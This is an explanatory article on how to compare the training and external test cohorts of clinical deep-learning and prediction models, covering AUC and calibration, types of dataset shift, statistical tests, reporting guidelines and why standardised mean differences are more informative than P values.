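# Comparing training and external test cohorts to judge whether a clinical deep-learning model generalises

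## Why compare the patients a model was trained on with those it was tested on?

A clinical deep-learning model is a computer program that takes in data about a patient, such as a scan, a microscope slide or a series of measurements from a bedside monitor, and returns a prediction, usually a probability. The prediction may be a diagnosis, such as whether a skin lesion is a melanoma, or a prognosis, such as whether the patient will die within a month. The program uses a neural network, a long chain of simple calculations with up to millions of adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers until the outputs fit what happened to past patients. Because nobody writes the resulting rule by hand, people have to test the model to find out which patients it works for.

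Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift*, trained networks for early detection of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, using the vital signs, laboratory results and demographics of intensive-care patients. They had three large collections of patients, one Swiss and two American. A network trained on one of the American collections scored 0.676 on Swiss patients, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A network of the same design trained on Swiss patients scored 0.748. To find out why the American-trained network did worse, one has to know how the two groups of patients differed.

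### Cohorts and kinds of test

A model's training cohort, which guidelines also call the development cohort, is the group of patients whose data the developers used to build it. An external test cohort is a group of patients from another hospital, region or period whose data the developers did not use.

Developers usually begin with an internal test, which uses data from the same source as the training data. They hold back a random share of the patients, or repeat the training and testing with a different tenth left out each time. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, object when authors call the held-back patients independent, since they come from the same dataset as the training patients. A temporal test uses patients from the same or a similar setting in a different period, and a geographical test uses patients from other centres.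 Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues (2015), in *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies*, also include tests that move a model between primary and secondary care or from adults to children.

Researchers disagree about which tests count as external. Van Calster and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, count a temporal test as external, while Collins and colleagues class a split by period or by hospital as internal if the developers make it while building the model. Calling these evaluations "tests" avoids confusion over the word "validation". Medical statisticians use it for all of them, but machine-learning engineers reserve it for the data on which they tune a model's settings, as Alpers and Westphal (2026) point out in *An estimand framework to guide model and algorithm validation in predictive modelling*.

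### What the performance figures measure

Suppose a model estimates the probability of cancer for each of ten patients. The four with cancer score 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. The six without cancer score 0.7, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the disease whom the model flags, and specificity is the share of patients without it whom the model does not flag. Calculating either requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags three of the four patients with cancer, a sensitivity of 75%, and leaves five of the six others unflagged, a specificity of 83%.

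The AUC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the outcome scores above a randomly chosen patient without it. Four patients with cancer and six without make 24 pairs, and the model gives the patient with cancer the higher score in 22 of them. In the other two, the patient without cancer who scored 0.7 outranks a patient with cancer. The AUC is therefore 22/24, or 0.92. It measures what statisticians call discrimination, and for a yes-or-no outcome it equals the c-statistic. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, note that what counts as a good value depends on the field, since 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard.

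Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. The ten scores add up to 4.0, so the model predicts four cancers, which matches the actual number, but this shows agreement only on average. Full calibration requires that one in ten of the patients who score 10% has cancer, and likewise at every other score. Checking this takes far more than ten patients.

If every score is halved, the order of the patients doesn't change, so the AUC stays at 0.92. But the scores now add up to two expected cancers, when there are four. The highest score is now 0.45, so if the threshold stays at 0.5, the sensitivity is zero. A study that reports only the AUC would not reveal either problem.

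Testing a model on different patients can change its discrimination without changing its calibration, or the reverse, because the two depend on different features of the data. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024) shows that sensitivity, specificity and AUC depend on how the inputs are distributed among patients with a given outcome. Calibration depends on how often the outcome occurs among patients with given inputs.

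### Case mix and the four shifts

A covariate is a recorded characteristic of a patient, such as age, sex or biomarker status. Case mix is the joint distribution of patient characteristics, disease severity and outcome in a cohort. Two cohorts can differ in case mix even if each is half male and half elderly, because the elderly patients may all be men in one cohort but not in the other. Covariate balance is the similarity of the covariates' distributions in two cohorts.

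The covariates in a comparison table, such as age and tumour stage, are largely the inputs of a model that works from clinical measurements. Most of them are not inputs to an image model, which receives pixels, so balance in the table is only indirect evidence that the training and test images are alike.

To say how two cohorts differ, write X for the inputs and Y for the outcome. Their joint distribution factorises in two ways:

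P(X, Y) = P(X) × P(Y | X) = P(Y) × P(X | Y)

The vertical bar means "given", so P(Y | X) is the probability of the outcome for a patient with particular inputs. A prediction model tries to estimate this probability. Different kinds of shift change different factors.

**Covariate shift** changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Van Amsterdam's example is a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes, trained on general-practice patients and tested at a diabetes clinic. The clinic has many more diabetics. If we assume that a diabetic of 60 runs the same risk in either place, the clinic will record more events only because of this difference in patients.

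**Prevalence shift** changes P(Y) but not P(X | Y). For example, a model that detects stroke on brain scans might be moved from a general hospital to a stroke centre that receives suspected cases by referral. Strokes are more common there but look the same on the scan. *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* describes three datasets with very different prevalence. In the test set from Duke, 36 of 78 cases were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 at Emory and 447 of 449 in a third collection. The patients' ages also differed, so this was not a pure prevalence shift, which is rare in real cohorts.

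**Concept shift** changes the relation between the inputs X and the outcome Y. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, describe an international project in which centres use slightly different grading scales, or senior radiologists label the images at one site and trainees at another. The same image can then get different labels at different sites. Prevalence shift also changes P(Y | X), by Bayes' rule, because an ambiguous shadow is more likely to be a stroke where strokes are common. Unlike concept shift, it leaves P(X | Y) unchanged.

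**Acquisition shift** comes from differences in equipment. Castro and colleagues add a third variable, Z, for the patient's true anatomy, and treat the image X as an imperfect measurement of it. An acquisition shift changes P(X | Z), so the same anatomy produces a different image. In their example, a prostate cancer model is trained on images from a high-resolution 3-tesla research scanner and then used on ordinary 1.5-tesla machines. The research patients are also younger, so there is also a covariate shift. A table of ages would show the age difference but not the change of scanner.

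Terminology varies between authors. Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models*, define an "event rate shift" in which the outcome becomes more frequent while P(X) stays fixed. This is a change in P(Y | X), so it is not the prevalence shift defined above. A higher outcome rate in the external cohort could reflect covariate, prevalence or concept shift, and readers cannot tell which from the printed percentages without knowing something about how the patients came to be in the cohort.

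### Reproducibility and transportability

*Assessing the generalizability of prognostic information* (Justice et al., 1999) distinguishes reproducibility from transportability, and the case for comparing cohorts rests on this distinction. A model is reproducible if it predicts accurately in new patients from the population it was built on, and transportable if it does so in patients from "a different but plausibly related population".

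Suppose a network is trained at a referral hospital where nearly all the patients have advanced disease. Its developers then test it at a second referral hospital 500 kilometres away, and the AUC is about as high as before. This suggests that the network did not merely fit the quirks of its first sample (overfitting). But the two hospitals have similar patients despite the distance between them, so the test provides almost no information about performance on early disease, which hardly anyone at either hospital had.

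Debray and colleagues built their framework on the distinction between reproducibility, shown by a good result in near-identical patients, and transportability, shown by a good result in different patients. The AUC alone cannot distinguish the two. In their worked example on venous thrombosis, one of three external cohorts was so similar to the training cohort that it tested little more than reproducibility. They also warn of spin, since authors can claim broad generalisability after testing a model only in very similar patients. Most real comparisons fall between these extremes, so Collins and colleagues treat similarity as a continuum.

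Authors often do not specify what they were testing. Alpers and Westphal read 90 papers from 2021 that appeared to report an external test. Of these, 56% stated specifically what kind of transfer was being tested, 26% described it vaguely, and the rest only discussed an external test as future work. Where the description is vague, comparing the cohorts gives readers the best evidence of what was tested.

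Van Amsterdam extends this reasoning to argue that if both the AUC and the calibration stay the same in a new setting, the most likely explanation is that the setting was not meaningfully different. On this view, finding no change in either measure is weaker evidence of robustness than finding that one changes while the other stays the same. The inference assumes that the settings differ only in case mix, which is a strong assumption to make about two hospitals.

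A test cohort that resembles the training cohort can still be useful. A hospital that wants to use a model on its own patients next year needs evidence of reproducibility and has little use for evidence that the model works on another continent. Riley and colleagues insist that a test has little value unless its cohort represents the people for whom the model is meant. They give the cautionary example of the UK Biobank, a large research collection that recruited only people aged 40 to 69, so a test in it doesn't show how a model performs in anyone younger or older. A difference between cohorts is useful when it matches a difference between the training patients and the patients on whom the model will be used.

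Evidence from an external test is specific to the patients tested. For example, a model in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* that predicts death in patients with cirrhosis was developed on 7,239 hospital patients from 115 centres, where its AUC was 0.815. In 28,670 US veterans, its AUC was 0.859. The veterans differed substantially from the hospital patients in age, disease severity and mortality, so this was a real test of transportability, and the model discriminated well. But 96% of the veterans were men, so the result is good evidence for older men with a different severity of disease and almost no evidence about women.

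A single external test shows how a model performs in only one other cohort. *Pitfalls of single-study external validation*, which examines a model for outcomes after a type of brain haemorrhage, warns that measured performance can depend heavily on which cohort researchers choose. Justice and colleagues compared generalisability to a scientific hypothesis, which becomes more credible as it survives more tests in more diverse settings. Van Calster and colleagues agree that many tests are needed but argue that no number of them justifies calling a model "externally valid". Comparing the cohorts is just as important when a model performs poorly. *Beyond AUC*, a guide for cancer specialists, treats a drop in performance in an external cohort as expected and informative, and advises researchers to look for its cause by comparing the two cohorts' patients, measurements, treatments and outcome definitions.

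### Why balance means something else in a trial

Readers who know clinical trials may misread the comparison table because it resembles one in trial reports. The trial table compares patients who received the treatment with those who did not, and researchers hope to find no differences between them, so that they can credit a difference in outcome to the treatment. Where doctors choose who gets a drug, they may give it to younger patients, who would have lived longer anyway. Age is then a confounder because it influences both treatment and survival, producing an association between them that the drug did not cause. Randomisation removes the link between age and treatment. Researchers without a randomised trial match or weight their patients to achieve a similar balance.

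An external test does not estimate a treatment effect. Researchers run the unchanged model on new patients and measure how well it ranks them and how accurate its probabilities are. If those patients are ten years older than the training cohort, the AUC is still a fair estimate of how well the model ranks patients of that age. A good AUC is then evidence that the model works in older patients than those it was trained on. A difference that would be a problem in a trial's baseline table can therefore be the most valuable row in a model study's table, provided the model did well. If every row matches, the study tested reproducibility, which is whether the model performs as well on new patients similar to those it was trained on.

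A problem like confounding does return when a reader compares two performance figures. If the AUC was 0.90 at the training hospital and 0.82 at the external one, the model may have learned patterns specific to the first hospital, or the second hospital's patients may be harder to tell apart. The difference in patients makes it hard to know which, much as age obscured the answer in the drug comparison. Researchers can reweight one cohort to resemble the other and see how much of the gap remains, which helps explain the result but isn't needed for the external test to be valid.

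## Which variables and tests do published studies use?

A comparison table usually has a column for each cohort, a row for each characteristic and a last column of P values. The table in *Survival prediction in gliomas based on MRI radiomics combined with clinical factors* is typical. The researchers built a model on public-archive data from 331 patients with glioma, a kind of brain tumour, and tested it on 165 other patients. The rows include age, sex, tumour grade and two molecular markers, and the text gives survival. Grade 4 tumours, the most aggressive, made up 82% of the training cohort but only 34% of the external one. Median survival was 498 days in the training cohort and 777 in the external one.

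### Why these characteristics appear

Hospitals record age and sex for nearly every patient, so researchers can almost always compare them. Both also affect how common a disease is and how a body looks on a scan. Researchers compare stage and grade because they indicate how hard the test cases were. A large, advanced tumour is usually easier to find than a small, early one.

A biomarker is a measurable molecular feature of a disease, and it can be a covariate or the outcome. The glioma study had a biomarker as a covariate. Mutations in the IDH gene, which mark a slower-growing form of the tumour, occurred in 19% of the training cohort and 48% of the external one. *Independent Testing of Published CT Models for PD-L1 Status* (O'Shea, Horst and colleagues, 2026) had a biomarker as the outcome, and tested whether models could estimate the level of PD-L1 from CT scans of lung cancers. PD-L1 is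 a protein that helps tumours evade the immune system, and doctors use its level to decide who receives immunotherapy. At least half the tumour cells carried the protein in 21 of the 225 external patients, but in none of the 94 training patients.

Outcome frequency has its own row because predicted probabilities depend on it. In *Interpretable machine learning models based on CT radiomics for predicting chemoradiotherapy response*, treatment eliminated the rectal tumour in 22% of the training cohort and 41% of the external cohort. A model trained at the 22% rate will predict too few successes in the external cohort unless its inputs account for the difference.

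For a prognosis, readers also need the length of follow-up. A cohort followed for one year will have fewer recorded deaths than one followed for five, even if the patients are equally ill. Missing values can also distort the comparison. *Association between preoperative neutrophil percentage-to-albumin ratio and survival outcomes* (Yilamu, Yusufu and colleagues, 2026), a study of colorectal cancer, had values of the tumour marker CEA for all 581 training patients but lacked them for 60 of the 483 external patients. If the hospital measured CEA only when doctors suspected advanced disease, the recorded values would make the external cohort look sicker than it was.

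Cohort tables seldom include scanner settings. *Single-slice ct body-weight prediction with image and metadata fusion* is an exception and lists tube voltage with age, sex and weight. Its percentages for sex are based on image slices, and some patients contributed several. The standard tests assume independent observations, so running them on slices gives P values that are too small.

### Which test goes with which variable

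Each test starts from the null hypothesis that the cohorts do not differ in some respect. The P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, a difference counts as significant when P is below 0.05.

| Variable | Usual test | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Age, or another roughly symmetrical measurement | t-test | The two means are equal |
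| A skewed measurement, such as a blood marker | Mann-Whitney test, also called the Wilcoxon rank-sum test | The two distributions are the same, so neither cohort tends to have higher values |
| Sex, stage, biomarker status or a yes-or-no outcome | Chi-squared test | Each category has the same share of patients in both cohorts |
| The same variables, with few patients in some category | Fisher's exact test | As for chi-squared |
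| Any continuous measurement whose spread or shape matters | Kolmogorov-Smirnov test | The two distributions are the same at every value |
| Time to death or relapse | Log-rank test | The risk of the event is the same in both cohorts at every point in time |

The t-test divides the difference between two means by its standard error. In Welch's version, which allows the cohorts to have different spreads, the formula is

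t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

where m is a cohort's mean, s its standard deviation and n its number of patients. *CT-based texture analysis predicts BRAFV600E mutation in calcified papillary thyroid carcinoma* gives a mean age of 41.1 years (standard deviation 13.3) for 263 training patients and 46.3 years (8.28) for 100 external patients. The difference of 5.2 years divided by a standard error of 1.17 gives a t of about 4.5, and P is far below 0.001.

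A few extreme values can dominate a mean. In the rectal cancer study, CEA averaged 20 in the external cohort with a standard deviation of 51. Since CEA cannot be negative, a few patients must have had very high levels. The Mann-Whitney test avoids this problem by using only the order of the values. It pairs every patient in one cohort with every patient in the other and calculates the proportion of pairs in which the patient from the first cohort has the higher value. This is the same calculation as the AUC, with the two cohorts replacing the groups with and without the outcome. A result of 0.5 means that neither cohort tends to have higher values. Yilamu and colleagues chose this test after a Shapiro-Wilk test indicated that most of their measurements were not normally distributed.

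For categorical variables, the chi-squared test calculates how many patients would fall in each cell of the table if the proportions were equal, then sums (observed − expected)² / expected over all the cells. Its P value relies on an approximation that becomes unreliable when expected counts are small, so a common rule is to use Fisher's exact test when any expected count is below five. Fisher's test calculates the probability directly from all the tables with the same row and column totals. It is also valid in larger cohorts, and O'Shea and colleagues used it for every categorical variable in their 319 patients.

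Readers can repeat a chi-squared test from the published counts, which sometimes reveals a mistake. The thyroid study reports P < 0.001 for age, sex and BRAF mutation. The value for age is correct, but the counts for sex (27% men in the training cohort and 23% in the external cohort) give a P of about 0.44. The counts for BRAF mutation (62% and 50%) give about 0.045.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test can detect differences that leave the average unchanged. Suppose everyone in one cohort is aged between 58 and 62, while half of the other cohort is aged 40 and half is aged 80. Both have a mean age of 60, so the t-test finds no difference, and neither does the Mann-Whitney test. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions, which give the share of patients at or below each age. At age 57 those shares are 0% and 50%, a gap of 0.5. With 50 patients in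 each cohort, P would be well below 0.001.

Survival times need a separate method because some patients are censored, meaning that they are still alive when the study ends or when they leave it. The log-rank test includes these patients for as long as they were observed. If a patient dies when 60 of the 100 people still under observation belong to the training cohort, the test assigns 0.6 of an expected death to that cohort and 0.4 to the external cohort. It then adds up the expected deaths and compares each cohort's total with its actual deaths. The test has little power when the survival curves cross, for instance when more patients die soon after surgery at one hospital but more die later at the other. A significant result does not show whether the cohort with worse survival had sicker patients or worse treatment.

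Some tables show cohorts side by side but give P values for a different comparison. Duan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical predictive modeling for post-ERCP cholangitis in biliary stricture patients*, predicted infection after an endoscopic procedure on narrowed bile ducts. Their main table has three cohorts, but each P value compares patients who developed an infection with patients in the same cohort who did not. A reader who took these P values for comparisons between hospitals would be misled about nearly every row. The comparisons between cohorts are in the text and show large differences. Benign narrowings accounted for 29% of the training cohort and 13% of the external one, and gallstones were present in 34% and 14%.

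The column headed "training set" can mislead too. O'Shea and colleagues tested three models that other teams had built on 72, 125 and 153 patients. They used their own training set of 94 patients to put the image measurements on a common scale and to refit one of the models. Their table therefore compares the external patients with these 94, not with the patients used to build the original models. The two groups still differ sharply in most rows. For example, 79% of the training set had no cancer in the lymph nodes, whereas every external patient had cancer there. The researchers had restricted the external cohort to stages IIB to IIIB, which probably explains much of that gap.

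### Examples from deep learning

*Deep learning-based prediction of HER2 status from breast diffusion-weighted MRI* trained a network to predict from scans which tumours were HER2-positive. HER2 is a growth-promoting protein that some breast cancers produce in excess and that some drugs target. The study had 156 training patients, 39 internal test patients and 44 external test patients. HER2-positive tumours made up 47%, 46% and 50% of these groups, and the mean ages were 49.7, 47.3 and 50.1 years. The study reported no significant difference in any characteristic.

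Ki-67, a marker of how fast tumour cells are dividing, came closest to differing significantly between the cohorts. It was high in 74% of the training cohort, 69% of the internal test set and 55% of the external test cohort (P = 0.051). That P value comes from a test of whether all three proportions are equal. The chi-squared statistic is about 5.95, just under the 5.99 needed for significance with three groups. Comparing only the training and external cohorts also gives about 5.95, but the threshold for two groups is 3.84, so P falls to about 0.015. Including the internal patients raised the threshold while adding almost nothing to the statistic. The two-group comparison is the relevant one for judging an external test, and it shows that the external tumours were less often fast-growing.

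Takemura, Miyake and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically applicable and generalizable deep learning model for anterior mediastinal tumors*, reported no P values comparing their training and external test cohorts. Their network outlines tumours at the front of the chest, between the lungs, on CT scans. They trained it on 485 patients scanned at 13 Japanese hospitals and tested it on 164 scanned at 121 others. Median age was 58 in both cohorts, but the mix of tumours differed enough to be clear without a test. Thymic carcinoma, an aggressive cancer, made up 21% of the training cohort and 43% of the external one, while thymoma, which usually grows more slowly, made up 60% and 45%.

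The researchers measured performance with the Dice score, which is twice the volume shared by the network's outline and the radiologists' outline, divided by the sum of the two volumes. A perfect match scores 1, and the external average was 0.82. The researchers called the results across so many hospitals "compelling evidence" of generalisability, but acknowledged that the way patients were selected limits this claim. Although the scans came from 121 hospitals, all the patients had reached the same national cancer centre, most of them by referral.

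Their subgroup results suggest that the table comparing the cohorts omits the most important variable, tumour size. The Dice score was 0.82 for both thymoma and thymic carcinoma, so the large difference in diagnosis between the cohorts probably had little effect on the average. But the score was 0.86 for tumours over 8 cm and 0.77 for those under 5 cm. Without the sizes in each cohort, readers cannot tell whether the external tumours were easier or harder than the training ones. A separate table lists scanner makers, but only for the external cohort. All the external scans had slices 5 mm thick, while the cancer centre's own scanners had also produced slices of 7 and 10 mm.

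The pathology study *Translational deep learning models for risk stratification to predict prognosis* used digital images of tissue slides to sort patients with gastric cancer into high and low risk. It compared 248 training patients with 44 test patients by age, sex, stage, survival and risk group, and found no significant differences. The mean ages, for example, were 65.1 and 65.3. But this was an internal test, so the close match shows only that one collection was divided evenly.

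Other networks predict a biomarker from slides, which can make a laboratory test unnecessary. The review *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers* lists several that estimate tumour mutational burden, the number of mutations in a cancer, which helps to predict the response to immunotherapy. For example, Shimada and colleagues (2021) used slides from 201 Japanese patients with colorectal cancer and 77 patients in The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public American collection, and reported an average AUC of about 0.94. The biomarker is the outcome for a model like this, so its row in a comparison table is directly relevant to calibration. Differences in staining or scanner between the two sources would not appear in the table.

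Authors tend to treat a column of P values above 0.05 as a good result. *3D intratumoral heterogeneity-based quantitative score from chest CT* compares 910 training patients with 391 external ones, finds no significant differences and calls the cohort "well-balanced". But significance depends partly on sample size, so a small study can miss a large difference. In *An interpretable radiomics–deep learning nomogram from whole‐body bone scintigraphy*, with 580 training and 574 external patients, the difference between median ages of 65 and 68 gave P < 0.001. In the much smaller HER2 study, a difference of 19 percentage points in Ki-67 was not significant.

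### What guidelines and regulators ask for

*TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) is the main reporting guideline for prediction models. It replaces a 2015 version and applies to both regression and machine learning. Two of its 27 items deal directly with comparing cohorts.

Item 16 of the *TRIPOD+AI Expanded Checklist (Explanation & Elaboration Light)* (2024) requires authors to identify differences between the training and test data in the type of care, inclusion criteria, outcome or predictors. The item concerns how these are defined, and definitions could differ even if the patients were identical, for example if one hospital counts deaths within 30 days and another counts deaths before discharge. According to the checklist, such differences may be intentional.

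Item 20c of TRIPOD+AI requires authors who evaluate a model to compare the distributions of important variables (demographics, predictors and outcome) with those in the development data. The expanded checklist suggests presenting means or medians, standard deviations or interquartile ranges, frequencies and the proportion of missing values in a table, and splitting it by outcome, as Duan and colleagues did. It does not mention significance tests, so the column of P values in many papers comes from the custom of authors and journals rather than from TRIPOD+AI.

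Neither item mentions scanners or staining. Item 9b requires authors to explain how and when they measured each predictor, which for an image model should include how the hospital made the images. CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging that was updated in 2024, has similar requirements. Reviewers who apply it check whether a study reports demographic and clinical characteristics for each part of the data, as in *Artificial Intelligence for Radiographic Diagnosis of Peri-Implantitis*. STARD-AI, for studies of diagnostic accuracy, was still in preparation when TRIPOD+AI appeared and was published in 2025. Studies that follow it should describe the datasets as well as the patients tested.

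PROBAST+AI is a tool for judging published studies. According to *Artificial intelligence for the diagnosis and prognosis of leprosy, leishmaniasis, and schistosomiasis*, the tool's applicability rating depends on whether a study's patients, predictors and outcomes fit the reviewer's clinical question or the model's intended use. Two cohorts could match each other perfectly and both still get a poor rating if neither resembles the patients the model is for.

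Regulators also focus on intended use. The EU AI Act of 2024 treats many AI medical devices as high-risk. Article 10 requires their training, validation and testing data to be relevant and sufficiently representative, and to take account of the geographical setting where the system will be used, but it does not prescribe a comparison table or statistical test. The Act's duties for high-risk systems are phased in over several years. In draft guidance issued in January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration asks manufacturers to describe their development and test data and explain how both represent the intended patients.

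### How often studies report the comparison

Many studies have no external patients to compare. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* found an external test in only 40 of 213 studies, and most of those 40 trained a model on one public dataset and tested it on another, such as a later year's edition of the same benchmark.

Studies that include an external test often don't compare its cohort with the original one. *Quality and transparency of reporting derivation and validation prognostic studies* (2022) covers 96 external tests of models that predict another stroke after a minor or temporary one. The researchers compared the distribution of important variables with that in the original cohort in only 21 of these tests (22%). In 71, they did not make clear whether the definitions of setting, eligibility, predictors or outcome had changed.

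In *Machine learning-based COVID-19 prognostic models lag behind in reporting quality*, Partheniadis, Talimtzi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 53 studies that all included an external test. Of the 31 that used conventional statistics, 17 included a table comparing the training and test cohorts. The reviewers did not score that item for the 22 machine-learning studies. Only 2 of those 22 met TRIPOD+AI item 16, on differences in definitions, and only 1 of the 31 conventional studies met the equivalent item in the older guideline. All 53 studies were published before TRIPOD+AI, so these figures show what authors reported without that guideline.

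Reviews of medical imaging suggest that deep-learning studies often fail to describe even one cohort. *Detecting papilloedema as a marker of raised intracranial pressure using artificial intelligence* covers 27 studies of eye images, 19 of which used deep learning, and most lacked clinical and demographic information. In *Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Reporting in Ophthalmology*, 10 of 27 studies gave the distribution of disease severity in the training data. The cancer review *Transparency and Representation in Clinical Research Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* found that 47 of 118 studies from 2016 to 2021 described at least one training or validation dataset. If a study doesn't describe its training cohort, researchers who later test the model elsewhere cannot compare their own cohort with it.

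Some reviews found better reporting. *Prediction Models for Maternal and Offspring Short‐ and Long‐Term Outcomes*, which concerns diabetes in pregnancy, found that both cohorts' characteristics were available for 10 of 12 externally tested models. The original researchers had done all of this testing themselves, using later patients from the same centre for nine of the models, so they had both sets of records.

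*Methodological and reporting quality of machine learning studies on cancer* describes differences between development and evaluation data as "consistently documented". In the COVID-19 review, Partheniadis and colleagues found that only 2 of 22 machine-learning studies reported such differences, but the two teams of reviewers may have applied different standards. The cancer reviewers judged that every study had clearly identified itself as prediction research, which is part of TRIPOD+AI's first item. Partheniadis and colleagues gave credit only when a study met every element of an item, and 3 of their 22 studies met the first one.

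## Does a non-significant test show that two cohorts match?

A P value above 0.05 does not show that two cohorts match, although authors often read it that way. Yang, Fan and Liu (2026), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model to predict comorbid hypertension*, compared 420 training patients with diabetes, 180 internal test patients and 300 patients from a community health centre. Every P value in their table was above 0.05, and they wrote that the results "confirm that the cohorts are statistically comparable". Some of those P values are wrong. The printed means and standard deviations give about 0.02 for age and 0.002 for body mass index (BMI), where the table has 0.18 and 0.14. Even if the printed values were right, the conclusion would not follow, because a P value above 0.05 means that a difference this large would not be surprising if the two populations were alike,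 and it may be no more surprising if the populations differ.

### How a P value mixes size with numbers

The standardised mean difference (SMD) measures the size of a difference separately from the number of patients. For a measurement such as age, it is

SMD = (m₁ − m₂) / √((s₁² + s₂²) / 2)

where m is a cohort's mean and s its standard deviation. For a yes-or-no characteristic, with p as the share of patients who have it, the formula is

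SMD = (p₁ − p₂) / √((p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / 2)

Both formulas express the difference between cohorts in units of standard deviation, so a reader can compare the difference in age with the difference in blood pressure or sex. Authors usually drop the minus sign. If a measurement follows a bell curve with the same spread in both cohorts, an SMD of 0.5 means that the average patient in the cohort with the higher mean has a higher value than 69% of patients in the other.

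The t statistic is roughly the SMD multiplied by a number that depends only on the cohort sizes:

t ≈ SMD × √(n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂))

A large t, which gives a small P value, can therefore come from a large difference or from many patients. *Determinants of image quality in transthoracic echocardiography* (Bana, Grafton-Clarke and colleagues, 2026) used 40,000 heart ultrasound scans to build a model that predicts poor image quality, and 30,597 to test it. Mean BMI was 28.4 in the training cohort and 28.1 in the test cohort, a difference too small to matter clinically. The SMD is 0.05, but the multiplier is 132, so t is about 6.8 and P is below 0.0001. The paper's table gives the same P value for age, where the means were 66.8 and 60.0 years and the SMD is 0.40. A reader who looked only at the P values would think the two differences equally important.

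If the researchers had only a thousandth as many patients, 40 and 31, with the same gap of nearly seven years in mean age, t would be about 1.7 and P about 0.1. That result would usually be read as showing that the cohorts are "comparable" in age, even though only the amount of data had changed.

### A published case with 112 and 33 patients

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of Factors Influencing Downtime During Continuous Renal Replacement Therapy*, studied intensive-care patients on continuous blood filtration. They predicted on which days the filtering machine would be idle for more than 2.4 hours. Their model was a scoring chart based on regression rather than a neural network, but they compared its cohorts as deep-learning researchers do. All the patients came from one Chinese unit. The 112 in the development cohort arrived between January 2019 and June 2022, and the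 33 in the test cohort arrived in the following 18 months.

Men made up 65 of the 112 patients (58.0%) in one cohort and 25 of the 33 (75.8%) in the other, a difference with a P value of 0.101. Age, BMI and two severity scores also gave P values above 0.05, which the researchers took as "indicating homogeneous baseline severity between time periods".

The SMD for sex is

0.177 / √((0.244 + 0.184) / 2) = 0.177 / 0.462 = 0.38

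which is almost as large as the age difference in the ultrasound study.

| Comparison | Cohort sizes | Values | SMD | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bana and colleagues, BMI | 40,000 and 30,597 | 28.4 and 28.1 | 0.05 | < 0.0001 |
| Bana and colleagues, age | 40,000 and 30,597 | 66.8 and 60.0 years | 0.40 | < 0.0001 |
| Pang and colleagues, men | 112 and 33 | 58.0% and 75.8% | 0.38 | 0.101 |

An SMD from so few patients is imprecise. Its variance is approximately

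(n₁ + n₂) / (n₁n₂) + SMD² / (2(n₁ + n₂))

which here is 0.0392 + 0.0005. The square root, 0.20, is the standard error. (The formula is for continuous measurements and only approximate for a characteristic like sex.) The 95% confidence interval, the range of true values reasonably compatible with the data, is 0.38 ± 0.39, or from −0.01 to 0.77. In percentage points, the test population could have anything from about 1 point fewer men than the development population to 32 points more. The data cannot settle whether the two periods had the same mix of men and women. They are compatible with no difference and with a very large one, and the best single estimate is still 18 points.

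The P value of 0.101 is also fragile. If one more of the 33 test patients had been a man, the same test would have given 0.0497. The software applied a continuity correction, a cautious adjustment for small counts, and P would have been 0.065 without it. With twice as many patients and the same percentages, P would have been about 0.01. If the true shares were exactly 58% and 76%, a study of this size would give a non-significant result more than half the time.

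A Bayesian calculation can give the probability that two groups differ by more than a chosen amount. *Bayesian two-interval test* (2021) reanalyses a comparison of treatment groups in which a non-significant P value had been taken as evidence of balance. With a uniform prior, which treats all values as equally likely before seeing the data, it finds a probability of 0.237 that the groups differed by more than 10 percentage points. The same kind of calculation for Pang and colleagues' patients gives a probability of about 0.77 that the two populations differ by more than 10 points in their share of men.

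The difference may still have been harmless. Sex was not an input to the model, and when Pang and colleagues added sex, age, BMI and the severity scores, the estimated effects of the model's five predictors changed by less than 6%. This is a better reason than the P value not to worry about sex, because it concerns how much sex matters to the prediction.

### Where the 0.1 limit comes from

Many researchers call a covariate balanced if its SMD is below 0.1. OHDSI (2024), a research network that studies health records, traces this limit to papers on propensity scores by Normand in 2001 and Austin in 2007. A propensity score is a patient's estimated probability of receiving a treatment, given the recorded covariates. Researchers match treated and untreated patients with similar scores, then use the 0.1 limit as a rule of thumb to check whether the matching has removed the differences between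 the groups.

Other researchers use other limits. *Early Parenting Program as Intervention Strategy for Emotional Distress in First-Time Mothers* cites both 0.10 and 0.25 and notes that there is no consensus. *Oesophageal cancer multi-disciplinary tool* uses 0.2 for a small difference, 0.5 for a medium one and 0.8 for a large one when comparing the training and test cohorts of a cancer model. The SMD of 0.38 for sex in the intensive-care study exceeds both 0.10 and 0.25, but falls between small and medium on the cancer study's scale. None of these limits is based on measurements of how much a difference between cohorts changes a model's performance. Using a single limit also means treating all covariates alike, although some predict the outcome strongly and others hardly at all.

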